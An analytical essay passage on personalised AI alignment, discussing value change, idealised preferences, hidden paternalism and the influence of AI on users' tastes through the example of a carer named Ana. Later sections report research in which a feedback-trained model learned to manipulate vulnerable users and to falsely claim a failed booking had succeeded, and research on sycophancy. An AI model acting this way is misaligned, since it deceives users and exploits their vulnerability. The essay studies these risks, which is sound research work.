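A shared standard takes no account of Ana's values, either before or after they change. Instability favours such a standard only if an out-of-date record of a user is a worse guide than no record. The Dutch correlations suggest that this is seldom true for broad values, because differences between people partly persist even after 12 years. It may well be true for a narrow preference that an assistant inferred from one conversation.

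The law lets people revise their wills, divorce and withdraw consent when they change, as Lang notes, and nobody treats this as a reason for the state to write one will for everybody. An assistant can likewise update its record of a user's values, ask when it is unsure, and prefer steps that the user can reverse. For Ana, this counts in favour of taking unpaid leave before resigning, unless she has good reason to resign at once.

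The shared standard also has an unstable source, because developers train assistants partly on people's ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies Slovic's work to those ratings. Pooling many people's ratings removes random errors, but not errors all raters share because of how the developer asked the question. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that systematic errors did far more damage than the same proportion of random ones. A quirk in the wording of a rating task can therefore affect the advice every user gets.

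Developers also change their minds. Anthropic, for example, published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Such a revision can be an improvement, but it can also change the advice given to millions of people whose values have stayed the same. With personal alignment, the advice each user gets can change when that user's values change.

Instability does support a shared standard for questions on which a user has no settled view. If Ana's answers to a question change with its wording, she has no stable view for the assistant to follow. It should then set out a few reasonable views, as it would for a stranger, rather than pick the answer she gave last.

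### Holding a person to an old self

Updating works only if the assistant actually does it, and critics worry that a remembered profile will hold people to what they used to want. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied this with a mathematical model published in July 2026. It describes three things: a user's values, the assistant's record of them, and the values that would suit the user's surroundings best, which drift over time. At each step:

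- the record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values;
- the user's values move a fraction *w* of the way towards the surroundings, because people learn from experience;
- the assistant pulls the user's values a fraction α of the way back towards its record.

If the surroundings drift at a constant speed, the user ends up behind them by a fixed distance:

lag = drift per step × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × *w*)

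In the researchers' standard settings, *w* is 0.05 and both α and λ are 0.1. Someone without an assistant would lag by 20 steps of drift, and someone with one by 40. If the assistant learned five times as fast, with λ at 0.5, the lag would fall to 24. The danger in this model comes mainly from combining a record that updates slowly with a strong pull. Tomašev and colleagues relate this to Pettigrew's theory by saying that an assistant that learns only from a person's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones.

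One proposal is that the assistant should weaken its pull and update faster when its user falls behind. Its proponents acknowledge that rapid updates could make the system swing back and forth, which might mean rewriting Ana's profile after every bad weekend.

These results come from equations and simulated people, and they depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes the strength of the assistant's pull on its user, so it can't show how strong that pull is in real life. It also counts any move towards the surrounding norms as an improvement. The researchers admit this is a limitation, since norms can change for the worse and old values may then protect people. The proposed remedy has the same weakness. To know that Ana has fallen behind, an assistant would need a view of what her values ought to be. If most people around her came to prefer professional care, it might treat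 her sense of duty as a lag to correct.

The model's results don't support a shared standard either. In an extension where the developer sets the values, those values pull constantly towards the centre and make distinct communities more alike. The underlying difficulty, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) state in *Constructive Alignment*, is that once designers accept that preferences change, they also need a view on which changes count as improvements.

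Lang looks for a way to avoid imposing such a view. He imagines an adviser that keeps one picture of who the user is and another of who she wants to be, and tries to narrow the gap. It can fail by "dropping anchor", holding the user to the values she started with, or by "chasing the horizon", accepting every new statement as a change of heart. His example is a vegetarian who wants to eat meat at a host's table and tells the adviser she no longer cares about the issue. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may really have changed, or she may be excusing a lapse.

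Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks what has changed and points out conflicts between what the user says and what she has done. It requires more explanation when a change is sudden and large, and if the evidence remains unclear, it keeps its existing view of her values. The user has to justify only the claim that she has changed, not the new values themselves. By default the adviser supports the values she has endorsed after reflection, but it remains open to the possibility that an apparent lapse may be the beginning of a better view.

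This is a sensible way to talk to someone, but Lang has not tested it on users, and it gives the assistant too much authority if the user must convince it that their values have changed. Some real changes are hard to explain. Ana may know that she can't go on caring for her father but be unable to say why, and requiring reasons would favour users who are good at giving them. Under the argument from self-determination, the assistant may remind her of what she said in March and ask whether it still holds. Unless she has asked it to hold her to an earlier resolution, her answer should settle the matter, even if the assistant suspects she is making an excuse.

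A user can correct an old record of her values only if she can read it. If the assistant stores the record as a numerical code, she may notice only that its advice keeps assuming something she no longer believes.

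## Should an assistant serve what users want or what they would want on reflection?

An assistant could have an accurate, up-to-date record of what Ana wants and still serve her badly, because getting what we want doesn't always do us good. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart because she doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. People may also not want something they would love, such as pineapple, because they have never tasted it.

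Wants can also be impulsive, as when Ana decides at midnight to resign because her father has phoned six times that day. And people sometimes stop wanting things only because they can't have them. Some critics of personal alignment conclude that an assistant should serve the user's idealised preferences instead. This seems to protect her from her mistakes without imposing anybody else's values on her. But somebody has to work out what those preferences are, and whoever does so gains a lot of influence over the answer.

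### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to explain adaptive preferences, wants that change to fit what a person can get. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster meant a change that happens without the person's awareness and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A Buddhist who deliberately trains herself to want less does not have adaptive preferences in this sense.

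Elster thought such cases defeat the view that it is right simply to satisfy people's desires. If desires adapted without limit, any policy would end up satisfying them, so we couldn't use the view to choose between policies. It also seems wrong to treat the fox's indifference as a good reason to give the grapes to someone else. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about people in lasting poverty, who may report being content because they have learned to expect very little.

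Suppose Ana applied for promotion twice, failed both times, and now says she never cared about becoming a manager. An assistant that accepted this without question would leave promotion off a list of what she would give up by resigning.

But adaptation can also be sensible. A runner who injures his knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to what he can do, and his new preference doesn't need correcting. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of them distinguishes them from sour grapes. Ana's assistant could apply this test by telling her that the manager's job is vacant again and asking whether she is glad to have lost interest in it.

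Her appraisal might itself be an adaptation. A woman whose family taught her that ambition is unbecoming may approve of her own lack of it. But anyone who rejects her appraisal for that reason has to say what she ought to want instead, and is then no longer relying only on her judgement.

### Four things an assistant could aim at

Suppose Ana tells her assistant on Sunday night that she wants to resign in the morning. In the past year she has written three resignation letters and sent none of them. She doesn't know that her employer lets carers work a three-day week.

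| Target | Evidence for it | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| What she says | Her request | Write the letter |
| What her choices show | The three unsent letters | Assume that she wants to keep her job |
| What she would want with the facts | Her aims, together with her employer's policy | Tell her about the three-day week |
| What an idealised Ana would want for her | A prediction of what she would think if she knew everything and reasoned perfectly | Any of the above, or something else |

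People's choices are no more reliable a guide to their values than their words. The unsent letters might show that Ana likes her work, or only that she is afraid of her boss. In the research agenda *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this point about any method that infers preferences from behaviour. Choices can reflect values, impulses, social pressure or addiction, and a ranking of options doesn't show which. Somebody who puts a career before relationships has the same ranking whether the reason is ambition or pressure from other people.

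Ana can check a guess about what she would want if she knew about the three-day week, because the assistant can tell her about it and she can see whether she likes the idea. She has no such way to check a claim about what she would want if she knew everything.

### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers developed the idea of an idealised person to explain what makes something good for somebody, long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the relevant facts at the right moments. Nobody praises, rewards or pressures the person or uses evaluative language, so any change in the desire comes from the facts alone.

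Ana might no longer wish to resign if she clearly pictured her pension at 70, but she would probably still believe that a daughter owes her father care. However, Brandt's test would count that belief as rational whether it survived because it suits her or because her parents instilled it too early for any fact to change it.

A fully informed Ana would not want to ring the pensions office, because she would already know what it would tell her, but the real Ana still needs to ring. To deal with this further problem, Peter Railton changed the theory in 1986, asking what the informed person would want her ordinary self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

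The theory is easier to apply to Lonnie than to Ana. Lonnie wants to feel better and is wrong only about how to do so, while Ana also has to decide how much her father's comfort matters compared with her own security. More facts may help her see what she is choosing between, but they may not settle how much weight to give each.

### Extrapolated volition

The best-known version designed for AI comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

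A helper who knows this could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he learns to be careful. All but the last get him the diamond, but only the first two let him make an informed choice. So knowing what someone would want isn't enough to decide how to help them get it.

Yudkowsky extends the idea of a person's volition beyond missing facts to include what they would want if they thought faster and were more like the person they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and without his hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

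He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now:

| Distance | How the person would respond | An example for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Short | They would readily agree once they heard the explanation | She should ask for a three-day week |
| Medium | They would agree only after long education and argument | Her guilt comes from her family's unequal treatment of sons and daughters, and she should stop acting on it |
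| Long | They could not understand it at all | No example is possible, because she would need concepts that she doesn't have |

Yudkowsky proposed this for the first superintelligent AI, not as a way to advise individuals. He wanted that AI to work out the combined volition of humankind and act only where people's volitions agree. He also suggested that the result should be a small set of background rules rather than control over the details of each person's life. He was still revising the idea when he published it, and warned readers that he might soon abandon it.

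For ordinary life, Yudkowsky recommended something much more modest. He thought a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where a friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky made an exception for genies, by which he meant machines with enormous power. He thought a genie would in effect be killing Fred if it warned him about a deadly wish and then granted it anyway. An assistant that writes letters is far more like the friend, but one that controls Ana's savings is a little more like the genie, so it has a reason to make sure she understands an irreversible transfer before carrying it out.

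Yudkowsky also suggested giving people's distant future selves more power to object to choices than to direct them. A prediction that people will regret something can justify caution even if they don't yet understand why, but a recommendation they can't understand needs much stronger support. If Ana's assistant predicts that she will regret resigning, it has good reason to warn her but little reason to talk her out of it.

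### Problems with the ideal adviser

If L. A. Paul is right that people have to live through some experiences to learn what they are like, Ana can't be fully informed before she chooses. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable, because no single point of view can take in all the lives a person might lead. Living them one after another would change Ana, so she would experience the office as someone who had already spent years caring for her father.

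Some lives can't all be experienced by the same person. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has never known other ways of life. Someone who has already lived many different lives couldn't experience what that is like. Erasing her memory between lives would avoid this, but she would need all the memories back at the end to compare the lives. Her verdict might then depend on the order in which the memories returned or on her temperament at the time.

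Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubts that such a verdict would have any authority. The same facts affect people differently depending on their character, so anyone able to absorb every fact about every possible life would need a character very different from Ana's. Ana could then reasonably ask why this person's advice should count for more than any other clever stranger's. Sobel adds that the idealised person might see ordinary human life as we see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

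These are objections to unlimited information. Ana doesn't need to experience every possible life to learn about the three-day week, and she remains the same person afterward.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions idealisation of any kind. We trust someone with a good watch and a clear view of it to tell us the time because those conditions help people get it right. Similarly, if some things were good for Ana whatever she thought of them, she would judge them better when calm and informed. But on Brandt's and Railton's theories, something is good for Ana because she would want it under ideal conditions. Enoch sees no reason, on such a view, to prefer her idealised wants to her actual ones.

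Sobel replied in a 2009 article that the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the happy marriage she imagines, which isn't available. Correcting her beliefs about the marriage directs her own concerns at the option she would actually get, rather than replacing them with someone else's. This is a convincing reason for correcting facts, but not for making her calmer, kinder or more consistent, because those changes alter her concerns and not just her beliefs about the options.

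An assistant has some influence over a user's choice even when it only corrects her factual beliefs. It could show Ana figures on poverty among women who left work in their forties, or a lonely widower's diary. Both might be accurate and relevant, and her choice might depend on which she took in more vividly. Brandt wanted every relevant fact to be equally vivid, which no actual answer can achieve. An assistant can limit its influence by starting with facts relevant to her stated aims and telling her what else she could ask about.

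### The charge of hidden paternalism

Suppose a company's assistant refuses to write Ana's resignation letter and tells her that resigning would be bad for her. She can dispute that. A company whose assistant serves what users would want on reflection can refuse her the same help and claim to be obeying her, on the grounds that the real Ana, informed and calm, wants to keep her job.

Nobody can observe this real Ana, so the company's staff, or a model they trained, must construct her by deciding which facts she would know, which of her feelings are distortions, and which of her conflicting wishes would give way. Someone who thinks careers matter most will tend to treat guilt about a parent as a distortion, while someone who thinks family matters most will tend to treat ambition as one. The company then presents its own idea of a good life to Ana as hers. Her protests don't count against it,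 because someone who is not yet informed and calm would be expected to protest. The company also doesn't have to defend its view, because it claims not to have one.

Isaiah Berlin described the political form of this danger in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Once rulers divide people into a lower self full of impulses and a higher self that knows better, they can ignore what people actually want and coerce them "in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves". Berlin accepted that coercing someone for their own good may sometimes be justified. He objected to the further claim that the person isn't being coerced because their real self has agreed, and called this a "monstrous impersonation".

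Berlin had in mind states that could imprison people, and an assistant that withholds a letter does far less harm. But while a citizen knows when the police have arrested her, Ana may never learn that her assistant acted on what it thought she would want on reflection instead of what she asked for.

One reply is to give the actual user a veto, as Yudkowsky recommended between friends. The assistant may predict what she would want on reflection and suggest it, but she decides. This answers Berlin's objection as long as she knows what she is accepting or rejecting. She can reject advice to keep her job, but she won't notice if the assistant leaves out a carer's benefit she has never heard of. A veto therefore protects her only if the assistant tells her when it has departed from her request and why. A veto also lets her make some mistakes, though soft paternalism would allow the assistant to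 check first that she means it.

### Is there a rational person inside?

The charge is even stronger if nobody has a single set of real preferences to discover. Many economists respond to evidence of inconsistent choices by trying to remove people's errors and satisfy whatever preferences remain. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent.

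They discuss a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even if he had unlimited powers of reasoning and knew that the cake's position doesn't change its taste or calories, he might still feel more like cake when he saw it first. He would be making no mistake in logic or fact, so removing his mistakes wouldn't reveal which he really prefers. In the same way, Ana may want to be with her father just after he has phoned and want her career when she is at her desk. Even if she reasoned perfectly, she might not find that one of these is her real wish.

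The example of the customer comes from a debate about nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that influence people without removing any option. The economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008). They wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which seems to rule out serving anybody else's values. But they also described bad decisions as ones people would not make if they paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Infante and his co-authors see the inner rational agent in this description.

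Sunstein replied to Sugden in 2018 by distinguishing kinds of cases. Some people already have a clear goal, like a driver who uses satellite navigation to reach an address. Others admit to a self-control problem, like a smoker who wants to stop. In both cases, people can judge by their own standards whether the help worked. But Sunstein conceded that this test may give no single answer when people would be content with more than one outcome, or when the nudge itself shapes what they come to want.

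The test therefore works when Ana asks for the cheapest way to keep her father at home, because she has set the goal. It may not settle whether she should resign, because she might later approve of either choice. Asking what a user would endorse on reflection, as Anthropic does in its rules on reliance, has the same limit.

### The knowledge problem

Even if people did have true preferences, somebody would have to find out what they were. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman list what a well-meaning planner would need to know, including how strong each bias is, what people already do to control it, how different biases interact, and how all of this varies between individuals.

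The interactions matter because one error can cancel another. Suppose Ana gives her old age only two-thirds of the weight she thinks it deserves, but also overestimates by half how much money she will need. The errors cancel out:

2/3 × 3/2 = 1

She therefore saves the right amount by her own standards. An assistant that corrected only her estimate of what she will need would make her save a third too little. Similarly, if Ana already leaves every angry letter in her drafts overnight, she doesn't need an assistant to add its own delay.

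Rizzo and Whitman were writing about laws and policies that apply to millions of people. An assistant is better placed, because it deals with one person and can ask her what she already does. More data about her would also help it estimate her biases, but it can't learn from data which of two conflicting wishes is the true one. If Ana resolves on Sunday to save and decides on Friday to spend, economists often call Friday's choice the biased one. Rizzo and Whitman object that this takes the side of the more patient self, and some people do save too much and enjoy too little.

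The assistant can avoid the problem by leaving the reflection to the user. It can point out that Sunday's plan and Friday's purchase conflict and ask Ana which one to follow. Her answer is an actual preference, so the assistant doesn't have to predict what she would want on reflection.

This is the strongest reply to the charge of hidden paternalism, but it has drawbacks. Questions can steer people, as the experiments on gambling showed. Reflection also takes time, and it suits people who like to talk about their values. A user who just wants a letter should be able to decline the questions and still get the letter.

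### Asking people which values they endorse

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to turn this kind of reflection into a procedure. They define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". If Ana is choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, she will check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

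They tested a method called Moral Graph Elicitation on 500 Americans representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one came from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one was about weapons at the Capitol riot of January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider when answering.

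If a participant replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. It turned the answers into a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit until it seemed right. Ana's card might be titled "Being there" and list moments when her father wants company more than treatment, and ways to help him without embarrassing him. This would guide an assistant much better than the word "family".

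Nearly all participants (97%) arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process, which typically took 15 minutes. People whose first answers were highly ideological felt as well represented as the rest. The method also scored higher on questions about trust and representation than a method in which people vote on each other's written statements.

These figures are better evidence that people accept the cards than that the cards are accurate. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave each of his students what he said was a personal character sketch. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average, though they had all received the same text. Values cards are more specific and people can edit them, so the comparison isn't exact. But the trial didn't test whether participants would have been just as happy with a well-written card based on someone else's interview, whether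 they got better advice from a model that used their card, or whether they still agreed with the card a month later.

*Full-Stack Alignment* builds on this work. Edelman and colleagues agree with the critics of idealised preferences that nobody can decide what counts as "full information", or which conditions distort a choice, without some outside judgement about what is good for people. They also reject serving whatever preferences users express, because an assistant that did so would reinforce impulses that users later disown.

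They propose "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value but don't prescribe which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which determines how to form a sentence but not what it is about. One limit is that a value must be part of living well in the person's eyes, not just a means to something else. Under another, a new value counts as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or shows how to balance two values that conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for example, might come to see both as parts of respect.

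Applied to assistants, this would produce what Edelman and colleagues call value-stewardship agents. If a user says she wants to live healthily, such an agent would find out whether she cares about energy and enjoyment or about improving her test results. It would also record its understanding of her values in a form she could inspect and contest. This is a good design, and it relies more on an ordinary clarifying question than on a theory of the ideal self.

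But the grammar is less neutral than the comparison suggests. Edelman and colleagues give love, responsibility and community as examples of legitimate values, but exclude "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means. For most people it probably is. But some users care about wealth or status for its own sake, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that models were already unusually bad at serving users who put power first. An assistant can ask such a user what the money is for. If he says he simply wants to be rich, it should accept that, as it would accept Ana's answer about her father.

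Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They leave open how to tell whether an agent is helping someone think or subtly manipulating them, and whether values collected this way lead to behaviour that users would endorse. Researchers could test the second question by giving some people advice based on their own cards and others advice based on a stranger's, then asking both groups about the advice months later.

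### From personal reflection back to a shared standard

A further stage of the 2024 trial moved away from personal alignment. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who exchanged one value for another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. When a majority agreed that they had, the researchers recorded a link from the old value to the new one. The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. The researchers then used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the values that ranked as wisest overall.

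When participants were shown where their own value had ended up, 89% thought the position was fair. *Full-Stack Alignment* later reports this as agreement that both the process and its output were fair, which is broader than what participants were asked. On the abortion question, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top as more judgements came in. The researchers take this as a sign that the method finds expertise, but the value appeared in only 22% of 60 conversations with these women, or about 13.

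Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the judgements may partly reflect how well it wrote. They acknowledge not knowing how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to show other participants a story in which the same person's values change in the opposite direction.

A graph like this is a shared standard, even though it starts from personal interviews. Suppose most participants thought a woman became wiser when she stopped acting from duty and learned to set limits on what she gave. A model trained on the graph would guide Ana towards the majority's idea of her moral growth. She might come to agree, but under Yudkowsky's rule for friends, the model could only suggest the change and would have to accept her refusal.

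A developer could still defend a uniform answer by arguing that all users would want it if they reflected long enough. Users may well converge on some points, such as not wanting an assistant to lie about their pension, but the designers of these methods don't assume convergence everywhere. Klingefjord and colleagues left some conflicts between values unresolved and suggested that the hardest ones may call for separate personalised models. Yudkowsky, quoted in the LessWrong forum's entry on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, similarly wrote that where extrapolation could lead to several different results, the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself". Nobody has shown that informed and thoughtful people would all agree on how much a daughter owes her father, so even an AI built to serve humanity's considered wishes would have reason to leave that question to Ana.

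## What if the assistant changes the values it is meant to serve?

Leaving the decision to Ana protects her only if the values she decides by are her own. An assistant that talks with her every day may influence those values, even if nobody designed it to.

Suppose Ana complains in March that her brother does nothing for their father. The assistant sympathises, she thanks it, and it records that she sees her brother as selfish. In later answers it assumes this is her view, so it plans her father's care without her brother and helps her write cooler messages to her brother. By September she has come to think he is selfish, and when she reads the assistant's notes about her, she finds them accurate.

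If an assistant learns from a user's reaction and its answers then change her a little, her next reaction may seem to confirm what the assistant learned. The assistant's profile of her can come to match her because the assistant corrected the profile or because she changed to fit it. A developer who measures only how well the two match can't tell which happened.

This loop threatens the argument from self-determination more directly than ordinary changes in a person's values over a lifetime do. If the assistant helped produce Ana's values, it may be serving the effects of its own earlier answers. Her approval can't settle the matter, because the standards she judges by may have changed too. She may come to want whatever her assistant is good at giving her, unlike Elster's fox, who stopped wanting grapes he couldn't reach.

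### A model of tastes that can change

Most methods of training AI represent what a person wants as one fixed scoring rule. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a family of rules, one for each state of mind the person could be in. In the paper's mathematical model, the AI's actions can change the person's state of mind as well as their situation. The designer then has to decide which state of mind's rule to use.

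In their main example, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him always want them. The first one scores −100 by his original tastes, and each later one scores +100 by his new tastes. A system that maximises the total of these scores will change his tastes if it plans at least three steps ahead.

A two-period example shows how much the assessment of an assistant can depend on whether we use a person's old tastes or her new ones. Ana likes to think problems through for herself. If the assistant leaves that taste alone, she rates its help 5 in each period. If it instead answers every personal question with a verdict, she is slightly irritated at first and rates its help 4 in the first period. By the second period she has come to like verdicts and rates the help 9, although by her old tastes she would rate it only 1.

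Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment, which give these results for Ana:

| Whose tastes count | Leaving her alone | Shifting her tastes | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 9 = 13 | Shifts them |
| Hers at the end | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 9 = 13 | Shifts them |
| Hers at the start | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Leaves her alone |
| Those she would have had without the assistant | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Leaves her alone |
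| Hers at each moment, but the assistant may not change them | 5 + 5 = 10 | Ruled out | Leaves her alone |
| Hers at each moment, looking only one period ahead | 5 | 4 | Leaves her alone |
| Those the developer considers correct | 10 by the old tastes | 5 by the old, 13 by the new | Depends on the developer |
| All those she could have, each with a veto | 10 by the old tastes | 5 by the old tastes | Leaves her alone |

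The definitions that favour shifting her tastes are close to common practice. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks maximise satisfaction at each moment. Standard training on people's ratings resembles scoring by final tastes, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

The longer an assistant works with a user, the more it can gain by changing the user's tastes. Shifting Ana's tastes lowers the score by 1 point at first and raises it by 4 in each later period. Even if the initial loss were 40 points, ten later periods would make up for it. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of tastes and a change that can't be reversed. If the new tastes give a higher average score in the long run, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will always favour the change once it plans far enough ahead.

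In the example, planning only one period ahead protects Ana unless verdicts please her right away. If the first period scored 6 instead of 4, the assistant would choose verdicts, even though the two periods together would score only 7 by her old tastes. Clickbait similarly wins a click today but loses the reader's trust later.

Serving her original tastes has other problems. If the assistant first builds its profile after six months of verdicts, it will treat her new tastes as the original ones and preserve them. Original tastes can also lead people into lives they dislike, as in an example Carroll and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to dislike the life. An assistant that served his ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. So would an assistant that served the tastes he would have had without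 it. Letting the developer decide which tastes are correct would again raise the objection of hidden paternalism.

A ban on changing tastes, or a veto for every set of tastes, avoids these outcomes but often leaves the assistant no permitted action. Suppose it had encouraged Ana to take up the piano. Practice is tedious, so the first period scores 4. By the second she loves playing and gives it 9, though an evening of practice would score 1 by her old tastes. The numbers are the same as before, but most people would welcome this influence. A rule based only on the scores must treat both cases alike, so it either allows the verdicts or forbids the piano. Carroll and colleagues found that each of their eight definitions either permits unwanted influence in some case or is too cautious to be practical.

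Ana might have wanted to become someone who loves the piano, and that wish matters a great deal to the argument from self-determination. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such a wish directly, because the model scores actions and outcomes but not the change of taste itself. The examples are also toy cases, which prove that each definition can fail but not how often it would fail with real users.

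### Learning to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would act on this kind of incentive. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, without telling it to manipulate anyone.

Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users who wanted support for violence or drug use. It also learned that when it failed to book a ticket, it should say the booking had succeeded or talk the user out of travelling. In one version of the therapy-like conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while behaving well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language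 were often no worse than before.

Other language models played the users, and the users' descriptions hinted at who was gullible, so vulnerable users may have been easier to spot than they would be in real life. The result is early evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't estimate how today's assistants behave.

### What a profile does to agreement

Tolety, Mika and colleagues, in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, argue that maximising personalisation with current methods will "almost inevitably" produce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured three possible sources of it. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when a model endorsed a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

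They first examined the human choices that developers use for training. In three collections of these choices, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, so the data only weakly support the idea that people teach models to flatter them. But among Arena voters, the margin rose to 23.4 points for mistaken claims about morality or other people. For the same kind of claim, the margin was −2.3 points in a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values, meaning that people there chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often.

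The second source was automated grading, in which one model trains another by marking its answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour agreement. A small model trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained on their opposites. Training on randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

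Personalisation had the largest effect. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user. Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 6.97 points on average. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the increase came from the profile's match with the user. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

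The people in these profiles were invented, and each model gave only one reply, so the experiment measures how profiles change models' replies, not any effect on people. The near-zero increase for Claude 4.6 Opus also counts against "almost inevitably". Still, a note that Ana resents her brother might be enough to make her assistant more likely to leave an unfair remark about him unchallenged, without any further training on her reactions.

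Tolety and colleagues ask whether agreeing with a harmless view is sycophantic when no fact could settle the question. If Ana says that a daughter owes her father care, an assistant that plans on that basis isn't flattering her. But whether her brother helps is a matter of fact, so when she says he never does, the assistant should remember that he drove their father to hospital last week. Personal alignment goes wrong when the assistant stores her remark about her brother as one of her values and stops checking it.

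### Handing over personal questions

Answers also influence the questions people ask next. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, distinguished questions that ask a model for a verdict from those that ask for help in reaching one. Ana could put hers either way:

| What she is doing | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Is my brother avoiding me? | What might explain why he hasn't phoned? |
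| Judging conduct | Am I selfish to want to keep my job? | How might different people see this? |
| Choosing | Should I resign? | What are my options? |
| Expressing herself | Write to my brother for me | Make my draft kinder |

A language model classified about 68,000 prompts from two public collections and 140,834 messages that 52 Americans donated from their chat histories. In the public collections, users asked for a verdict in more than 90% of personal questions about understanding people or judging conduct.

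In the donated messages, which ran from December 2022 to August 2026, the odds that a given user's personal question was a request for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. But requests for verdicts stayed flat as a share of all messages, partly because people asked less often for personal messages written from scratch. The larger public collection, which covered about a year, also showed no significant overall change. The trend therefore concerns how people ask personal questions, and it comes from a small group of regular users who agreed to have their histories analysed.

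Only 12 of the 52 people correctly identified how they most often used the assistant. After seeing a report on their messages, 19 said they would ask for fewer verdicts. One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Asking for a verdict can be a reasonable way to delegate a decision, but these people had delegated more often than they realised. An assistant that saved this habit as a preference for direct answers would make it the default.

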